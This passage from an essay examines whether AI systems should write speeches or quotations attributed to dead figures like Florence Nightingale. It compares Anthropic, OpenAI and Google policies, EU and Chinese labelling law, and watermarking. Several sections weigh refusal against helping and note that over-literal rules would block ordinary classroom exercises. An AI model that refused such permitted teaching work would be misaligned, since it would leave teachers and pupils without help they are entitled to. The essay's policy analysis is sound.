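The phrase "real public figures" excludes the fictional Nurse Brown. It also excludes Christopher Pelkey, who was real but not famous, although his family had more at stake in his words than a stranger has in Nightingale's. Anthropic's wording does not settle the harder question of whether the dead count. If they do, the neighbouring rule that Claude "avoids writing content involving real, named public figures" in creative work would discourage every historical novel with a real king in it. If they do not, such novels are unaffected, but Nightingale has no protection and the charity's leaflet is allowed.

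The table takes both rules literally and assumes that the dead do count.

| Request | Creative-writing rule | Quotation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom speech | Applies | Applies, because the last line urges vaccination |
| Labelled campaign | Applies | Depends on whether a label cancels the attribution |
| Unlabelled post | Applies | Applies |
| Invented quotation | Probably not, since a leaflet is hardly creative writing | Applies |
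| Debate exercise with a pupil as Nightingale | Applies | Applies |
| Historical novel | Applies | Only if the novel argues a case |

Anthropic needs both rules because a leaflet, a press release or an opinion column can contain an invented quotation without being creative writing. The literal reading is otherwise not much help, because it treats a school debate, where everybody in the room knows who is speaking, like a forgery.

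Other parts of the prompt suggest a less strict reading. On child safety, Anthropic uses "NEVER" and "MUST NOT", but here it says only "avoids". Under the two prompts of 9 November, Claude should also help by default and decline only when there is a specific risk of serious harm, which a debate speech does not create. Claude seems to have read the rule this way in a transcript that myersguo posted in *Claude, Revealed Extracting System Behavior Through Dialogue*. It offered to play historical figures for teaching but said it was careful about persuasive invented quotes. However, a model's description of its own behaviour is weak evidence of how it behaves.

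The drawback of the gentler reading is that the charity can use it too. One false quotation in favour of a useful vaccine will seldom cause serious harm, so the default of helping might permit the leaflet as well as the debate. The charity could also point out that Claude must not write malicious code even for "an ostensibly good reason", while the quotation rule contains no such phrase. But Anthropic's silence about good reasons is weak grounds for inventing an exception, especially for the request that the rule describes most exactly.

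Anthropic gives much more detailed instructions on copyright. The Fable 5.1 prompt has several paragraphs on it, including a cut-off date for old lyrics and a worked example about a blue cartoon hedgehog. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, doubts it was a coincidence that these paragraphs appeared within days of news that music publishers were suing the company. One worked example about a dead nurse would settle most of the questions above.

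### Performance in Claude's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company hopes to train into the model. Willison notes that its licence lets anyone reuse it and that it runs to more than 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Under its honesty standard, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it deals with, even through white lies or true statements that create a misleading impression.

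These norms apply to what the constitution calls "sincere assertions". When a user sets up a role-play or asks for a persuasive essay, both sides know that Claude is not stating its own views, so it isn't lying. Cicero's jury likewise knew that he was playing a part when he spoke as Appius, and the smoker who asks for a lecture from Marcus Aurelius knows that the chatbot is playing one. The constitution's account of honesty therefore permits that lecture, although a literal reading of the quotation rule forbids it. This defence would fail if a chatbot answered a plain question about flu vaccines as Florence Nightingale without being asked to, because the user would have had no part in setting up the performance.

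The charity's leaflet falls between these cases. The charity knows that Claude is inventing, so Claude deceives nobody in the conversation, but the nurse who reads the leaflet is outside it. Claude's own honesty therefore does not determine whether it should help. Under the constitution, that depends mainly on weighing possible harm to other people against the benefits of helping. The quotation rule settles such requests more quickly.

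On manipulation, the constitution tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also warns that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This is close to the test of announcing the method, and the unlabelled post fails both for the same reason.

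### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within limits set by OpenAI. These values agree in the case of the classroom speech but conflict in the case of the leaflet, where the response most faithful to the charity is the least honest to readers. OpenAI said it made the change because capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, so it is relying on the model to recognise the conflict.

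OpenAI's usage policies, which bind the user, are more specific. The October 2025 version prohibits impersonation, as well as using a person's likeness or voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. The second prohibition resembles the principle in OpenAI's statement with King's estate, but it applies only if people could be confused, so it would not cover a clearly labelled video. Nightingale cannot consent, so whether it covers a use of her likeness or voice depends only on whether that use could confuse people.

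Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) addresses two questions that Anthropic leaves open. It forbids users to impersonate an individual, "living or dead", without explicit disclosure and in order to deceive. This plainly covers Nightingale but permits the labelled campaign. Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harms. The charity would certainly claim that last exception. A company that accepted the claim would be deciding that vaccination is a good enough cause to justify forging a quotation, and other causes would soon ask for the same treatment.

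### A fixed rule or case-by-case judgement

The best argument for a fixed rule is that an AI system cannot predict where its text will go or whether a label will stay on it. Judgement works badly when the decisive fact is what other people will do with the text later.

Exceptions for good ends also need someone to judge the ends. Most doctors would easily agree that promoting vaccination is a good end, but campaigners on both sides of the assisted dying debate could ask the system to write as Nightingale, a nurse who cared for the dying. If the system helps only one side, its developer has taken that side in Nightingale's name. If it helps everyone who claims a good purpose, the exception covers everybody, because anyone can make that claim and the system cannot check it.

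The charity can still make its argument under the rule, but without the revered figure's name. Under the November prompts, Claude will write a persuasive case for vaccination, present it as the case its defenders would make, and close with opposing views or disputes about the evidence.

One objection to the rule is that it blocks an exercise teachers have used since antiquity. Theon's pupils wrote persuasive speeches for real people, and nobody has shown that this misled anyone. The rule also stops the wrong people, because a pupil who meets a refusal will probably give up, while someone determined to fake a Nightingale quotation can write one unaided in a minute. A defender can reply that models make fakes faster and more convincing. The *Question Time* experiment supports that reply for speeches, but the reply is less persuasive for an eleven-word sentence.

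Anthropic's constitution says that the company generally prefers good judgement to rules, but that firm rules make sense when mistakes would do serious harm, when judgement may be unreliable, or when flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate the system. A false quotation rarely does that much harm, but the other two conditions apply. The system lacks the facts to judge reliably, and people would have good reason to misrepresent their purposes if it made exceptions.

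The constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might send the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a Nightingale speech on flu vaccination. 900 are teachers, pupils or curious people, 80 are campaigners who would keep a label, and 20 would remove it. Refusing would turn away 980 harmless users and stop at most 20 others, most of whom could write the speech themselves. A speech with the label worked into its sentences would serve the 980, and the other 20 would have to rewrite parts of it to remove the label.

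Now suppose that 1,000 people ask for one sentence to print in quotation marks above her name, with no sign that it is new. Perhaps 50 are writing a novel or a lesson on fake quotations, and they can easily say so. The other 950 want a false attribution, even if some don't think of it that way. These numbers are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse either conclusion. Even if 200 of the 1,000 people who wanted a speech meant to remove the label, refusing would still turn away 800 who did not.

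An AI system should follow a fixed rule of refusing to write the invented quotation, whatever the cause, because the problem is clear from the request. The speech requires judgement. The system can ask about the audience or, better, write something that would do less damage if the answer is false.

### Four other ways to answer the charity

A system that declines to write the original speech can still offer the charity several things. One is a speech in Nightingale's voice that carries its own label:

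> I died in 1910, and a health charity has written this speech for me. At Scutari more of our soldiers died of disease than of wounds. I never heard of an influenza vaccine. The charity thinks my dislike of hospitals that harm their patients would have led me to support it. You would have to ask the charity for its evidence, since I cannot give you any.

This version keeps some of the drama, and readers can no longer mistake the line about the vaccine for her opinion. Someone could still post the sentence about Scutari on its own, but that sentence is true. Anthropic's rule, taken literally, might forbid even this version, which would be a good reason to read the rule less literally.

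The charity could also describe her views in the third person:

> In 1882 Florence Nightingale wanted hospitals to keep chlorinated soda on hand so that nurses could wash after a suspicious case. She never saw an influenza vaccine. We recommend the vaccine because staff who catch flu can give it to their patients, a reason she would have recognised.

Almost any sentence from this text can be copied on its own without creating a false attribution, because "she" marks her views and "we" marks the charity's. The weakest phrase is "a reason she would have recognised", which extrapolates slightly from her views, though it is clear that the charity is doing so.

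A real quotation needs its source and enough context to show what she was discussing:

> In *Notes on Hospitals*, Florence Nightingale wrote that the very first requirement in a hospital is "that it should do the sick no harm". She was writing about hospitals that made their patients sicker, long before there was a flu vaccine. Hospitals can still harm patients when staff bring flu to work.

This option depends on the quotation being genuine, and language models sometimes make up quotations and references. Anthropic used to have Claude Sonnet 3.5 warn users that it might invent citations. Someone at the charity should therefore find the sentence in the book before printing it. Under the Fable 5.1 prompt, Claude must not reproduce passages from books "in whole or in part", and the exception for works published before 1929 mentions only lyrics and poems. Read literally, this would stop Claude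 from copying out a sentence Nightingale wrote, as well as from inventing one for her, which Anthropic can hardly have intended.

Finally, the charity could find a living author who will put their name to the advice:

> I run infection control on this ward, and I have the flu vaccine every October. In a typical year it prevents perhaps half of the illness it is meant to prevent, which is worth it to me for the sake of patients having chemotherapy. If last year's injection made you ill, I'd like to talk with you before you decide.

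The charity must find a real nurse who agrees with every line, and print the nurse's name beneath the text. Otherwise the text is still a forgery, attributed to someone less famous. If the charity can find one, this version is the best of the four for changing minds honestly, because it is the only one that includes how well the vaccine works, and its author can answer questions. It does not help a teacher whose subject is Nightingale, who should get the speech with the built-in label.

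### What the law requires

Two large jurisdictions now require labels on AI-generated content. The European Union's duties are in Article 50 of its AI Act.

| Rule | Applies from | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Developers | Add a machine-readable mark |
| EU, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 | Whoever uses the system to publish | Disclose deepfakes and some public-interest text |
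| China, labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms and users | Add visible notices and hidden metadata |

In the EU, the charity would have to disclose that a video of a computer-generated Nightingale was artificial if she counts among the "existing persons" in the Act's definition of a deepfake. For an evidently artistic or satirical work, a discreet notice is enough. The duty for text is weaker. It covers text that informs the public on matters of public interest, surely including a vaccination leaflet, but does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises companies to consider whether their review would meet that standard and whether they could prove it.

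This exemption makes sense for a newspaper that uses AI to draft weather reports, but its effect on the charity is strange. Article 50 requires a notice if the charity publishes the invented quotation without review, but not if a member of staff reads it, approves it and prints it over the charity's address. Other laws on misleading the public might still apply, since Article 50 deals with how a text was made, not with whether Nightingale said it.

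China's measures are stricter. Chatbots and writing tools must put a visible notice at the beginning or end of generated text, or at a suitable point within it, and services must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata. Platforms check for the hidden label and warn readers when they find it. A service may give a user a copy without the visible notice on request, if it explains the user's duty to label the text and keeps a record for at least six months. Anyone who then posts the text must declare that it is AI-generated. The unlabelled post would break these rules on a Chinese platform, whatever cause it promoted.

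Developers have begun to comply with the European duty. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company has signed the EU's code of practice on marking, and Claude models launched there since 2 August support marks from launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that the company applies them outside Europe too. According to United Nations University, the marks cover the API as well as the chat products, so, unlike the system prompt, they reach the firm building the poster generator. Releasebot's *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes* reports that Anthropic extended text watermarks to three older models on 3 November 2026, though they may not apply when developers change the settings that control how the model picks its words.

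These marks would do little for a nurse reading the leaflet, because she cannot see them. Barnes & Thornburg point out that an invisible mark does not replace the publisher's duty to disclose a deepfake. A mark also shows only that Claude handled the text at some stage. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could carry one because Claude tidied or translated it. A test for the mark might therefore flag a genuine Nightingale letter that Claude had translated into French, but it would miss a quotation that a person forged by hand.

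Short quotations are also a problem for watermarking. A text watermark usually hides a statistical pattern in the choice of words, and a detector needs a fairly long passage to find it. "The nurse who refuses vaccination brings the enemy into the ward" is only eleven words long, so anyone who doubts that the line is Nightingale's will still have to search her writings.
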